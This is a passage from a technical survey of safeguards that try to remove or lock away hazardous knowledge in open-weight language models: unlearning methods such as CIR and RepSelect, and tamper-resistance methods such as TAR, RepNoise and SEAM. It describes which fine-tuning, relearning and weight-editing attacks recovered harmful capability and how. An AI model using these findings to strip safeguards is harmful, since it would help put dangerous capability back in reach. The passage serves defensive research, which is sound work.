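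In Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues remove the average direction and the strongest few components from the representations before they compute the unlearning loss, so the loss mostly measures changes along weak components. A developer can combine MCU with CIR, which acts one stage later by filtering the updates that this loss produces.

RepSelect makes one large update instead of many small ones, and it damps the shared directions without removing them completely. The developer first trains a small add-on that makes the model better at the forbidden material, so that the relevant features are active. With the add-on in place, the developer runs the forget set through the model once and adds up the weight gradients without applying them. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts, then gives a set of directions $v_i$ with strengths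 $\lambda_i$, called singular values. The developer damps the strongest $k$ directions (512 by default), applies the result to the weights and discards the add-on. For a representation $a$, the damping is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

Here $\langle a, v_i\rangle$ is the size of $a$ along direction $v_i$, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ singular values. Suppose there are three directions with singular values 8, 4 and 1, and that $a$ has components of those same sizes:

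$$8-\left(1-\tfrac18\right)8=1,\qquad 4-\left(1-\tfrac14\right)4=1,\qquad 1-(1-1)\,1=1$$

All three components become 1, so the strongest direction no longer dominates. Directions outside the top $k$ stay as they were.

RepSelect applies this damping to both the input and output sides of the summed gradient, so entries of 8, 4 and 1 in that gradient become 1/8, 1/4 and 1. This reduces the originally strongest direction's share of the update's squared size from 79% to less than 2%.

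### How much survives relearning

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from WMDP-Bio and its computer-security counterpart, WMDP-Cyber. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on general text had risen by 0.1%. Then they retrained the model on 80% of the unlearned facts for 100 passes and tested it on the other 20%. After this retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best alternative on biology and 30 times on security, even though they had allowed the alternatives 30 times as much disruption. These multiples are so large partly because the alternatives barely lowered accuracy.

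In 50 other runs, relearning mostly reversed only the unlearning done after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Sondej and Yang concluded that unlearning lasts if it does no measurable harm elsewhere. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models or subjects.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect much more broadly, comparing it with five other methods on three models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They used five forget sets, covering hazardous biology, computer security, facts about famous people, abuse of animals, and sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they say). To compare the methods at equal disruption, they stopped each one once the model's predictions on 128 passages of general text had drifted from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.01 (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities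 differ). They tuned every method over 30 trials, fine-tuned the resulting models for ten passes on related text that excluded the test items, and recorded the worst outcome.

Each model's score was the average probability it gave to each token of the unwanted answer. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, the reduction in this probability that remained after the attack was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best alternative, with a median of 10. Scores on the general exam MMLU stayed within 1% to 2% of the original model's.

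On hazardous biology, the original Llama model gave the answer tokens a probability of 16.8% after the attack, compared with 14.8% for the model treated with NPO (negative preference optimization), a common method, and 3.8% for the one treated with RepSelect. When the models wrote freely, the original's answers contained 28.3% of the words in the reference answers, and the RepSelect model's contained 16.9% at worst. Some of those words would probably appear in any answer to the question.

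Other attacks on the same model recovered less than fine-tuning did. These included rounding the weights to lower precision, training on harmless biology text, and training only in the weak directions where RepSelect makes its edits. RepSelect and NPO differed most when the prompt included five worked examples, which raised the NPO model's score from 14% to 51%, almost exactly the original model's level, while the RepSelect model's score stayed near zero.

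Unlearning had little effect within the budget unless the strong directions were damped, and damping both sides of the gradient worked better than damping one. Leaving out the add-on made no difference on the two WMDP sets but lost 14% to 66% of the benefit on the other three. The researchers also confined the edit to one band of components at a time. Edits in the weaker bands generally removed more, and the attack reversed less of the removal, which supports the view that the location of the edit matters. In later experiments, measuring the directions on the retain set and dividing by the squared singular values worked even better. Sondej and colleagues now recommend that version, though their main results do not use it.

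RepSelect worked much less well on behaviour than on facts. For abuse of animals, the lasting reduction was only about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds over a 50-token answer, leaving about 0.1% of the original probability ($0.87^{50}$). But that is the probability of one exact wording, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Fine-tuning also reversed much of the initial effect, raising the Llama model's probability from 12.8% to 17.8%, above the original model's 15.6% before any attack.

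MCU adds a useful but smaller gain. Xiao and colleagues tested it with RMU and with the loss that Sondej and Yang had used, called MLP breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original directions. The results with MLP breaking on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber after relearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning | MMLU after biology unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
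| Original model (no relearning) | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| MLP breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 64.9 |

Guessing would score about 25%. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU alone barely helps here. On WMDP-Cyber, CIR does even better with SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), a training technique that makes the result less sensitive to small weight changes.

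In a control experiment, Xiao and colleagues replaced the 32 strongest directions with 32 middling or random ones. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber after relearning rose from 31.6% to about 37%, the same as with CIR alone, so the benefit comes specifically from avoiding the strongest directions.

All these attacks were weaker than what a determined person could mount. RepSelect's biology attack used ten passes over 282 short texts, probably fewer than 300,000 tokens in total. That is about a thousandth of the 305 million tokens in the 42-dollar run described earlier. The attackers also trained the model on facts that were not in the test. This is a good way to find out whether the old knowledge is still in the model, but it does not show how quickly someone who has the facts could teach them to the model again.

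### Facts, skills and habits

Selective editing is worthwhile only if the weak directions contain enough of the capability. They plausibly do for isolated facts. But a broad capability, such as working out why an experiment failed, may have few features of its own and depend mostly on general knowledge used in a particular order.

The published tests provide little evidence about such skills. The tests of CIR and RepSelect used a version of WMDP from which earlier researchers had removed the questions that test skills. They were then limited to questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, which left 189 in biology. Sondej and Yang estimated that full protection in biology and security would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. They warned that CIR might not suit harmful tendencies, because the relevant features are common in ordinary text. RepSelect's weaker results on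 animal abuse fit that warning.

It is also unclear how specific the weak directions are to the dangerous capability. In three other models, forget-set sentences activated the strongest components more than retain-set sentences did, and the weakest components less. The table of components for Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern. The top ten components account for a four times larger share of forget-set variance than of retain-set variance, while the ratio near the bottom is only 1.4. A weak direction may therefore be one along which ordinary text varies very little, rather than one that only the dangerous capability uses. Low variation would be enough to make an edit there slow to reverse and to limit its damage to other capabilities. Rare but harmless knowledge could depend on the same directions.

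### What a small disruption budget can miss

A disruption budget is likely to overlook rare harmless knowledge. RepSelect's budget depends on 128 general passages, few of which probably contain much immunology. The only check close to the removed subject used 57 passages of biology text from the web. The unlearned model's continuations contained 30.8% of the words in the real ones, compared with 31.3% for the original model. The small difference is reassuring for ordinary biology text, but the check did not test whether the model can still answer a difficult question about vaccine design. Xiao and colleagues used only MMLU and general text for their checks.

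Standard methods have considerably damaged knowledge close to the removed subject. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) unlearned hazardous biology from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tested it on ordinary virology questions requiring written answers. The original model answered 34.3% correctly, the RMU version 24.7% and the NPO version 5.4%. RMU's multiple-choice average over biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 72.7%. The two declines aren't strictly comparable because the formats differ, but the average again seems to understate the loss of nearby knowledge. Lee and colleagues did not test CIR, RepSelect or MCU. Those methods may well do better, and the same virology questions could test this.

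A larger budget gives more protection. When Sondej and colleagues raised RepSelect's budget from 0.01 to 0.3, the probability of the hazardous answer after the attack fell to 0.5%. But the model then scored 49% on MMLU, compared with 71% for the original.

### When the harmful and the legitimate knowledge are the same

Some knowledge cannot be divided into harmful and harmless parts. A fact about how a virus enters cells may help both someone designing a vaccine and someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. If both need the same fact, no direction in the model separates their uses of it, so an edit that removes it for one also removes it for the other.

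Lee and colleagues give some idea of how common this may be. They plotted a model's representations of hazardous and ordinary virology questions on a two-dimensional map. The region that contained 90% of the hazardous questions also contained 43% of the ordinary ones. Each representation has 5,120 numbers, and reducing them to two loses a lot of information, so the two sets may be easier to separate than this overlap suggests.

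*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that, before removing anything, the developer run harmless questions from the same field through the model and map the main directions they use. This should help protect neighbouring knowledge if the hazardous questions use at least some directions that the harmless ones don't. If they use none, the developer has to choose between leaving hazardous knowledge in the model and losing harmless knowledge. Lee and colleagues avoid having to choose by training the model to refuse hazardous questions while leaving the knowledge in it. This doesn't remove the capability, and they intend it only for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

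Connections between facts also affect what unlearning leaves behind. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with facts about Harry Potter and US senators, in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. To measure entanglement, they built a network linking people, places and things that texts mention together, and gave a question a high score if it named well-connected members of that network.

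Before unlearning, the models recalled more entangled facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method retrained the models to give generic answers instead of the real ones. The correlation weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33, so the more entangled facts were still more likely to leak. The other method combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, and the correlation became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly damages the parameters that many of the forgotten facts share, so recall drops most for the most entangled facts.

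To test for cause and effect, Shah and colleagues reworded questions to name more or fewer connected entities while asking for the same fact. When they added connections, recall rose from 11% to 69% under generic retraining and fell from 13% to 4% under gradient ascent, though the added names may also have worked as ordinary hints. Entanglement in this study describes the source texts, not features inside the model, and the researchers didn't test relearning or any selective method. Still, the results give developers a reason to test well-connected and isolated facts separately, because an average over both could hide facts the model still recalls. Selective methods avoid shared features, so they might leave the best-connected facts most intact, but nobody has checked this.

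### Effects on later harmless training

None of the studies of CIR, RepSelect or MCU measured benign trainability. Sondej and colleagues did fine-tune their unlearned models on harmless text, but only to see whether the removed facts would come back. Their method probably does little harm to benign trainability, because it leaves the strong, shared directions almost unchanged. If the formula from Xiao and colleagues is right, most of the early learning in fine-tuning happens along those directions. By the same reasoning, selective editing should do little to slow down someone who trains the model on the removed facts themselves, because the model keeps the general features that help it learn biology quickly.

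## Training a released model to resist harmful fine-tuning

A selectively edited model can still learn about as well as before, so other methods try to change how it responds to fine-tuning. The developer searches for weights that work well in ordinary use but make harmful fine-tuning fail, take too long to be worthwhile, or ruin the model. Unlike SpecDef, which makes all fine-tuning fail, these methods try to block only harmful fine-tuning.

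### Task blocking

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, called this idea task blocking. They wanted an attacker to gain nothing by starting from the released model instead of from random weights. For an attacker with $n$ examples of the harmful task, they measured the gain as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

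Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta^{r}$ for random weights, $D_n$ for the attacker's data and $M$ for the score on the harmful task. The maximum runs over every fine-tuning procedure $f$ the attacker has the resources to try. The gain is usually large for an ordinary pretrained model, and the goal of task blocking is to make it zero or less. Henderson and colleagues defined a similar measure for computation, which matters more when harmful data is plentiful, but they tested only the data version.

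Earlier researchers had tried to strip information about an unwanted task from a model's current representations. The algorithm that Henderson and colleagues proposed, MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring), instead trains against what the model would become after an attack. It has two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for $K$ steps, as an attacker would:

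$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{k-1})$$

The outer loop then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)$$

The useful-task loss keeps the model good at its intended task. The subtracted sum favours starting weights whose fine-tuned copies are still bad at the harmful task. MLAC discards the copies and repeats the process many times. Meta-learning normally uses this nested structure to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly, but MLAC reverses the sign of the fine-tuned copies' loss.

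MLAC also strengthens its simulated attacker by tuning the attacker's learning rate and output layer. On yes-or-no tasks, it applies the best available linear correction to the answers before scoring them. Without this correction, the model could appear to fail by answering wrongly every time, and an attacker would only have to flip the answers to get the right ones.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model for classifying text, using professional biographies labelled by gender and occupation. They tried to stop the model from being fine-tuned to identify gender while keeping its usefulness for identifying occupation. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because with the original pronouns even a randomly initialized network passed 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. They then ran MLAC for 50,000 steps, gave a simulated attacker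 50 attempts at fine-tuning, and used the evaluation data to choose the attacker's best settings.

At every dataset size, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a random network did. Removing gender information without simulating an attack had no apparent effect. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough to bring results close to the random network's, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps.

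The blocked model still classified occupations, and after fine-tuning on a few examples it did so better than the ordinary BERT-tiny. But MLAC's training had included occupation classification, which favoured the blocked model in this comparison. Henderson and colleagues left fine-tuning on other harmless tasks to future work. Their result shows that, for one tiny model, weights exist that block one task and keep another when the developer can name both.

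### From one simulated attacker to many

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same structure to image models and varies the simulated attacks much more. It draws a learning rate at random from five values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, and a batch size between 50 and 250. It either keeps the model's final layer or replaces it with a fresh one, then fine-tunes for 50 steps. Between rounds of simulated attacks, it trains the model on its original task to repair the damage.

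Deng and colleagues also changed the loss. MLAC raises the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log \hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's score for that answer has size $1-\hat y$, so it grows as the model gets worse, and training tends to diverge. SOPHON can instead minimise $-\log(1-\hat y)$, whose gradient has size $\hat y$ and shrinks as the model gets worse at the harmful task. Another option is to train the model towards giving every answer the same probability.

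The loss based on correct answers needs labelled data and targets one task, such as guessing a person's race from a photograph of their face. The equal-probability loss needs only the photographs, but it suppresses every classification task that uses them, including harmless ones.

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues took an image classifier with 54 million parameters and tried to stop it from learning CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the data, the fine-tuned original model reached about 85% accuracy and a network trained from scratch reached 63%. The protected model reached at most 15%, where guessing gives 10%. Its accuracy on its original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%, which is 19 mistakes instead of 2 on the 500 test images.

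They also protected an image generator against learning to produce faces. After 20 passes, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. Its error on the original images rose from 0.478 to 0.500.

SOPHON slowed attackers but did not stop every attack. When Deng and colleagues trained the protected classifier for 50 passes with three other standard update rules, two of them raised its accuracy to 76% and 79%. They estimated that an attacker could do 10 to 13 points better than by training from scratch, with about ten times the effort. SOPHON's stated design goals do not address harmless fine-tuning on new tasks.

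### TAR and language models

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought simulated attacks to a chat model with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the representation of each forget-set token towards its own fixed random vector. It then trains for 750 outer steps against simulated attacks of 64 steps each, minimising

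$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The retain loss combines prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's representations of that text. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between protection and usefulness.

Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the outcome of 64 training steps would take too much computation for a model of this size, so TAR treats the attack as if it had added a fixed amount to the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. It also gets several attacks from each simulated run by treating points along the way as shorter attacks.

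The most important change was to the loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the attacker's cross-entropy, as MLAC does, the loss exploded for the first few steps of an attack but was soon low again, so an attacker only had to keep training. TAR therefore maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In training, this eventually kept the simulated attacker's predictions poor through all 64 steps. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model treated with a standard unlearning method succeeded in fewer than 20 steps.

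Tamirisa and colleagues built separate versions for biology, chemistry and computer security. They attacked each with up to 26 fine-tuning configurations, normally for 500 steps, and averaged the results. The hazardous-knowledge scores are from WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and all figures are percentages:

| Subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR before / after attacks | Unrelated MMLU subjects, original / TAR |
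|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 / 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 / 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

TAR protected against these attacks far better than RMU did, but the attacks were cheap. A run of 500 steps, with 64 examples per step and 256 tokens per example, covers about 8 million tokens. That costs about $1.30 by the arithmetic used earlier for the $42 run. Protection can also look strong on average even if one of the attacks works. TAR did worse against attacks that trained only a small add-on, and against some learning rates that were not used in its training.

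After the first release, other researchers found that TAR's results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced the original result to a bug that made the test attacks reuse example orders from TAR's own training. In the corrected tests, protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied after that.

### What TAR costs

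Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by 10.6 points on average. The biology version lost 12.6 points, about 30% of the original model's margin over guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues could reduce the loss by putting less weight on resistance. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1 instead of 4, the biology version lost only 4.8 points, but its WMDP score after attacks averaged 39.9% instead of 35.2%. The lower weight therefore gave most of the protection with less than half the loss in accuracy.

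These figures don't measure the loss in subjects related to the hazard, because Tamirisa and colleagues left those subjects out of the MMLU average and give no separate score for them. The loss there may well be larger. The biology forget set came from general texts on cell biology and a public set of biology questions, so TAR was training against a good deal of ordinary biology. But the retain set included other biology-related text, which may have limited the damage.

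The TAR paper tested harmless fine-tuning by training on economics texts. This raised the biology version's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and the chemistry version's from 58.6% to 62.8%, while hazardous knowledge barely changed. The result is evidence that TAR does not block all learning, but the paper does not report how much the original model gained from the same texts. Economics is also very different from biology, so the result may not carry over to harmless training on closer subjects.

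Tamirisa and colleagues warn that when TAR successfully resists an attack, the model's general performance also ends up low. Harmless users must therefore keep forget-set material out of their own training data, or they may get a poor model. That might be hard for people who work near the blocked subject, such as a biology teacher or a vaccine laboratory.

### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues avoided simulating attacks. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the representations that harmful fine-tuning would build on. Its loss has three terms:

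$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it, as in gradient ascent. The noise term measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise, and RepNoise reduces this distance at every layer.

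The argument for the noise term uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone asks a model one of eight equally likely questions. If its internal representation $Z$ identifies the question $X$ exactly, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is 3 bits. If $Z$ is noise that has nothing to do with the question, it is zero. The model's output $Y$ depends on the question only through $Z$, so it cannot contain more information about the question than $Z$ does:

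$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

If $I(X;Z)$ is zero, the later layers have no information about the input with which to construct a relevant answer. Gradient ascent makes the representation less useful for predicting the harmful answer, but it can leave $I(X;Z)$ high, in which case it only suppresses the capability. RepNoise aims to remove the representation itself.

However, the inequality holds only while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the layers that produce $Z$, and the question still enters the model as text, so an attacker can train those layers to represent the question again. Rosati and colleagues argue that this retraining should take longer, relying on a simplified model of how training moves through the space of possible weights. In the 2026 paper described earlier, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues concluded that removing information does not certify resistance to tampering.

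The experiments support the claim that RepNoise does more than hide an output. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a protected Llama-2 chat model with seven billion parameters on 10,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm. At three learning rates, its harmfulness score ended between 0.12 and 0.13, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the original model. Without the noise term, the protected model reached 0.70 to 0.77, so the protection depended almost entirely on that term.

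They also built versions of the defence with some layers held fixed. A weaker attack raised the harmfulness score to only 0.10 when the last 12 layers were fixed, but to 0.73 when the first ten or so were fixed, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. The protection therefore depends on changing early layers, which is also where traces of a lost language survived in the speech models described earlier.

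A linear probe trained to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones was about as accurate on the model defended without the noise term as on the original, but less accurate on the RepNoise model. This suggests that RepNoise removes information that remains without the noise term. But the probe tests whether a model's representations distinguish the two kinds of input, not whether the model can fulfil a harmful request.

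MMLU fell only from 46% to 45%, and the largest drop on the seven general benchmarks was two points. On all five harmless tasks tested, the protected model's score after fine-tuning was within 0.01 of the original's. Rosati and colleagues then attacked the fine-tuned protected models. In four cases the harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.08, but in the fifth it rose to 0.27. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore weaken the protection unintentionally.

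Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that RepNoise needs paired safe and unsafe answers, which are expensive to collect, and that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it. Protection built on harmful questions also did not extend to toxic text generation.

The results from 2023 and 2024 have not held up well against stronger attacks. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against a fine-tuned RepNoise model, about the same as the 72.5% for an undefended newer-generation model. In a 2025 comparison that included TAR and RepNoise, most of the older defences failed under aggressive fine-tuning. Independent tests, covered later, are the better guide to how much protection remains.

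### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), who ran that comparison in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that the earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but don't prevent it. Each training step on harmful data still tends to make a protected model better at the harmful task. Their method, SEAM, tries to make each such step also damage the model's general ability.

Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary, benign data. An attacker moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_h$. For a small step, the benign loss becomes approximately

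$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta\, g_h) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

The attacker's step also improves the model's ordinary abilities if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises the benign loss if they point in opposite directions, where the product $g_h \cdot g_b$ is negative. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimize the cosine similarity between the gradients. Doing this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of parameters, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

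SEAM adds gradient ascent on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model in the process. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without this refusal training, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

Wang and colleagues protected the same Llama-2 chat model with 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary instructions. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 other harmful examples at different learning rates. The table gives harmfulness scores and average scores on four general tests, both in percent:

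| Harmful fine-tuning | Original: harmfulness / general | SEAM: harmfulness / general |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 / 51.6 | 5.0 / 50.8 |
| gentle | 47.3 / 51.7 | 2.6 / 47.9 |
| stronger | 80.4 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 39.3 |
| strongest | 79.5 / 50.2 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

After the strongest attack, the model produced strings of disconnected common words, which score zero for harmfulness because they say nothing.

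SEAM aims to do more than slow an attacker down. If a defence makes an attack take ten times as much training, anyone who does that training still gets a fully capable harmful model. Under SEAM, further training is meant to make the model worse, and in one test the model also collapsed after 50,000 very small steps. But a harmless user whose data resembles the harmful data could lose the model's general ability, whereas a defence that only slows training would only waste their time.

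Collapse is a weaker deterrent than it may appear. The damage is hard to repair. When Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, its general score rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. But an attacker doesn't need to repair the model, because they can go back to the copy they downloaded and try different settings. The defense therefore succeeds only if no setting within the attacker's budget produces a harmful model that still works.

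Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it raises harmfulness above 10% while the general score stays above 30%. No attack in their main series succeeded, but some in their other tests narrowly did. A protected Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters reached 12.6% harmfulness with a general score of 35.5%, and one with three billion reached 17.5% with a general score of 40.4%. When the attack on the Llama-2 model used kinds of harm that SEAM had not seen, the gentlest version of the attack produced 11.7% harmfulness with a general score of 49.7%. These harmfulness scores are still well below those of undefended models after the same attacks.

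The drop in general score before any attack also varied by model. It was only 0.8 points on Llama-2, but 6.3 points on the larger Llama 3 model, from 61.5% to 55.2%.

The protected Llama-2 model still learned well from harmless fine-tuning. On four standard tasks, it scored between 1.5 points below and 3.3 points above the original model. It also learned about as much as the original from questions on mathematics, medicine and law. A small share of harmful examples in otherwise ordinary data did not make the model collapse. When 20% of the examples were harmful, its general score stayed at 50.8%, and its harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original.

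The tests of SEAM and RepNoise mainly measured whether a chat model gives harmful answers, so they provide less evidence about capability removal than TAR's tests do. An attack on SEAM that edits the weights without fine-tuning succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the original model. The attack disables refusal, so the model presumably still had the harmful knowledge. A developer who wanted to remove that knowledge would have to combine SEAM with unlearning and test the combination.

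### Attacks the developer did not simulate

In all these defences, the developer chooses a sample of harmful data, and often some ways of training on it, and hopes the protection extends to whatever an attacker does later. It extends quite well to longer versions of the simulated attacks. MLAC simulated attacks of 16 steps and withstood up to 1,000, while TAR simulated 64 and mostly withstood 500. Simulating longer attacks also made TAR's protection last longer.

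TAR's protection extends less well to attacks of a different kind. An early version failed against attacks that combined harmless and harmful data, which brought its biology score back to an average of 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues included a short version of this attack in training, the score fell to 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but the patch came after someone had found the attack, which would be too late for weights already published.

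Tamirisa and colleagues added some of the 26 attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, and then improved TAR until it resisted them. Resisting most of these attacks is therefore weaker evidence about the next attack than resisting the same share of attacks that someone else designed after the model was finished. Similarly, after Wang and colleagues found that direct editing defeated SEAM, they used additional refusal training to cut that attack's success rate from 98% to 36%, but they had to know about the attack first.

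### Harmless tasks with similar gradients

The developer also has to sample from the harmless uses that should remain possible, but a larger sample may not be enough to protect them. Fine-tuning changes a model only through gradients, so if a harmless task produces nearly the same gradients as a harmful one, a defence that makes the harmful gradients useless or destructive will do much the same to the harmless ones.

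Suppose SEAM has pushed the harmful and general gradients to a cosine similarity of −0.9, an invented figure. Suppose also that the gradient from fine-tuning on legitimate vaccine research has a similarity of 0.84 with the harmful gradient, the overlap Sondej and Yang found between unlearning the capitals of France and Spain. The harmful gradient is then about 154 degrees from the general gradient and about 33 degrees from the vaccine gradient. The vaccine gradient must therefore be at least about 121 degrees from the general gradient, a similarity of about −0.52 or lower. The first steps of training on vaccine research would damage the model's general ability, as harmful fine-tuning would.

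Gradients from different kinds of data overlap in practice. Wang and colleagues compared the gradients that harmful answers and ordinary instructions produce in one layer of the unprotected Llama-2 model. The two groups differed along the main direction of variation but were mixed along the next two. After SEAM, they pointed in clearly different directions. The comparison used a broad set of everyday instructions as its harmless data, so it doesn't show whether SEAM could separate harmful virology from harmless virology.

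The closest test used prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless. Fine-tuning the protected model on 2,000 of these raised its general score slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%, and halved its rate of refusing safe requests, from 16% to 8%. These results are encouraging, but the fine-tuning changed only a small add-on to the model. In the other tests, training an add-on on harmful data lowered the general score only to between 44% and 49%, so a collapse was unlikely in this test whatever the data.

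The MLAC experiment shows that a developer can protect a harmless task very close to the blocked one, since both tasks used the same biographies. It worked because Henderson and colleagues chose occupation as the task to keep and trained on it throughout. A developer who wants to block help with biological weapons could likewise include vaccine design, diagnostics and food safety among the tasks to keep. To test whether other harmless tasks are protected too, they would need to fine-tune the finished model on a legitimate biology task they had left off that list, and compare its progress with the original model's.

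## Slowing fine-tuning through the shape of the loss

TAR, SEAM and similar defences work best against attacks that resemble the ones their developers sampled. Other researchers start from optimization theory. How fast gradient descent trains a model depends on the shape of the loss around the current weights, so a developer might reshape the loss on harmful data to make training on it slow, even in attacks that nobody simulated.

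### Gradient, curvature and condition number

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the model's weights. The gradient gives the direction and steepness of the slope at a point. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights downhill by the gradient times the learning rate, $\eta$. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes along a given direction, so a narrow valley has higher curvature than a broad one.

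The Hessian is a matrix that records the curvature in every direction, with one row and one column for each weight. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its smallest, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the curvature in the flattest. The condition number is the ratio of the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

A task is well-conditioned if $\kappa$ is close to 1 and ill-conditioned if $\kappa$ is large.

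A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss $\tfrac12(10x^2 + y^2)$ has curvature 10 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, so $\kappa = 10$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-10\eta$ and $y$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.2, $x$ overshoots zero and ends up further from it after each step, so the loss grows. A learning rate of 0.1 brings $x$ to zero in one step but shrinks $y$ by only 10% per step. The sharp direction therefore limits the learning rate, and most of the training steps are spent on the flat direction.

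For a loss shaped like a single bowl, with a suitable fixed learning rate, a classical result bounds the distance between the weights $w_t$ after $t$ steps and the best weights $w^*$:

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

The factor $(1-1/\kappa)^t$ falls to 1% after about 44 steps when $\kappa$ is 10 and about 4,600 when $\kappa$ is 1,000. For large $\kappa$, this takes roughly $4.6\kappa$ steps.

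This is an upper bound on the remaining distance, so it guarantees that a well-conditioned task trains quickly, but an ill-conditioned one can still train quickly too. In the two-weight example, an attacker who starts with an error in both weights gets the squared distance below 1% in at most 22 steps, half as many as the bound allows. If $y$ starts at its best value, a single step reaches the minimum however large $\kappa$ is. The losses of real neural networks are also not single bowls, so for them even the upper bound is only a guide.

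### Making only the harmful task ill-conditioned

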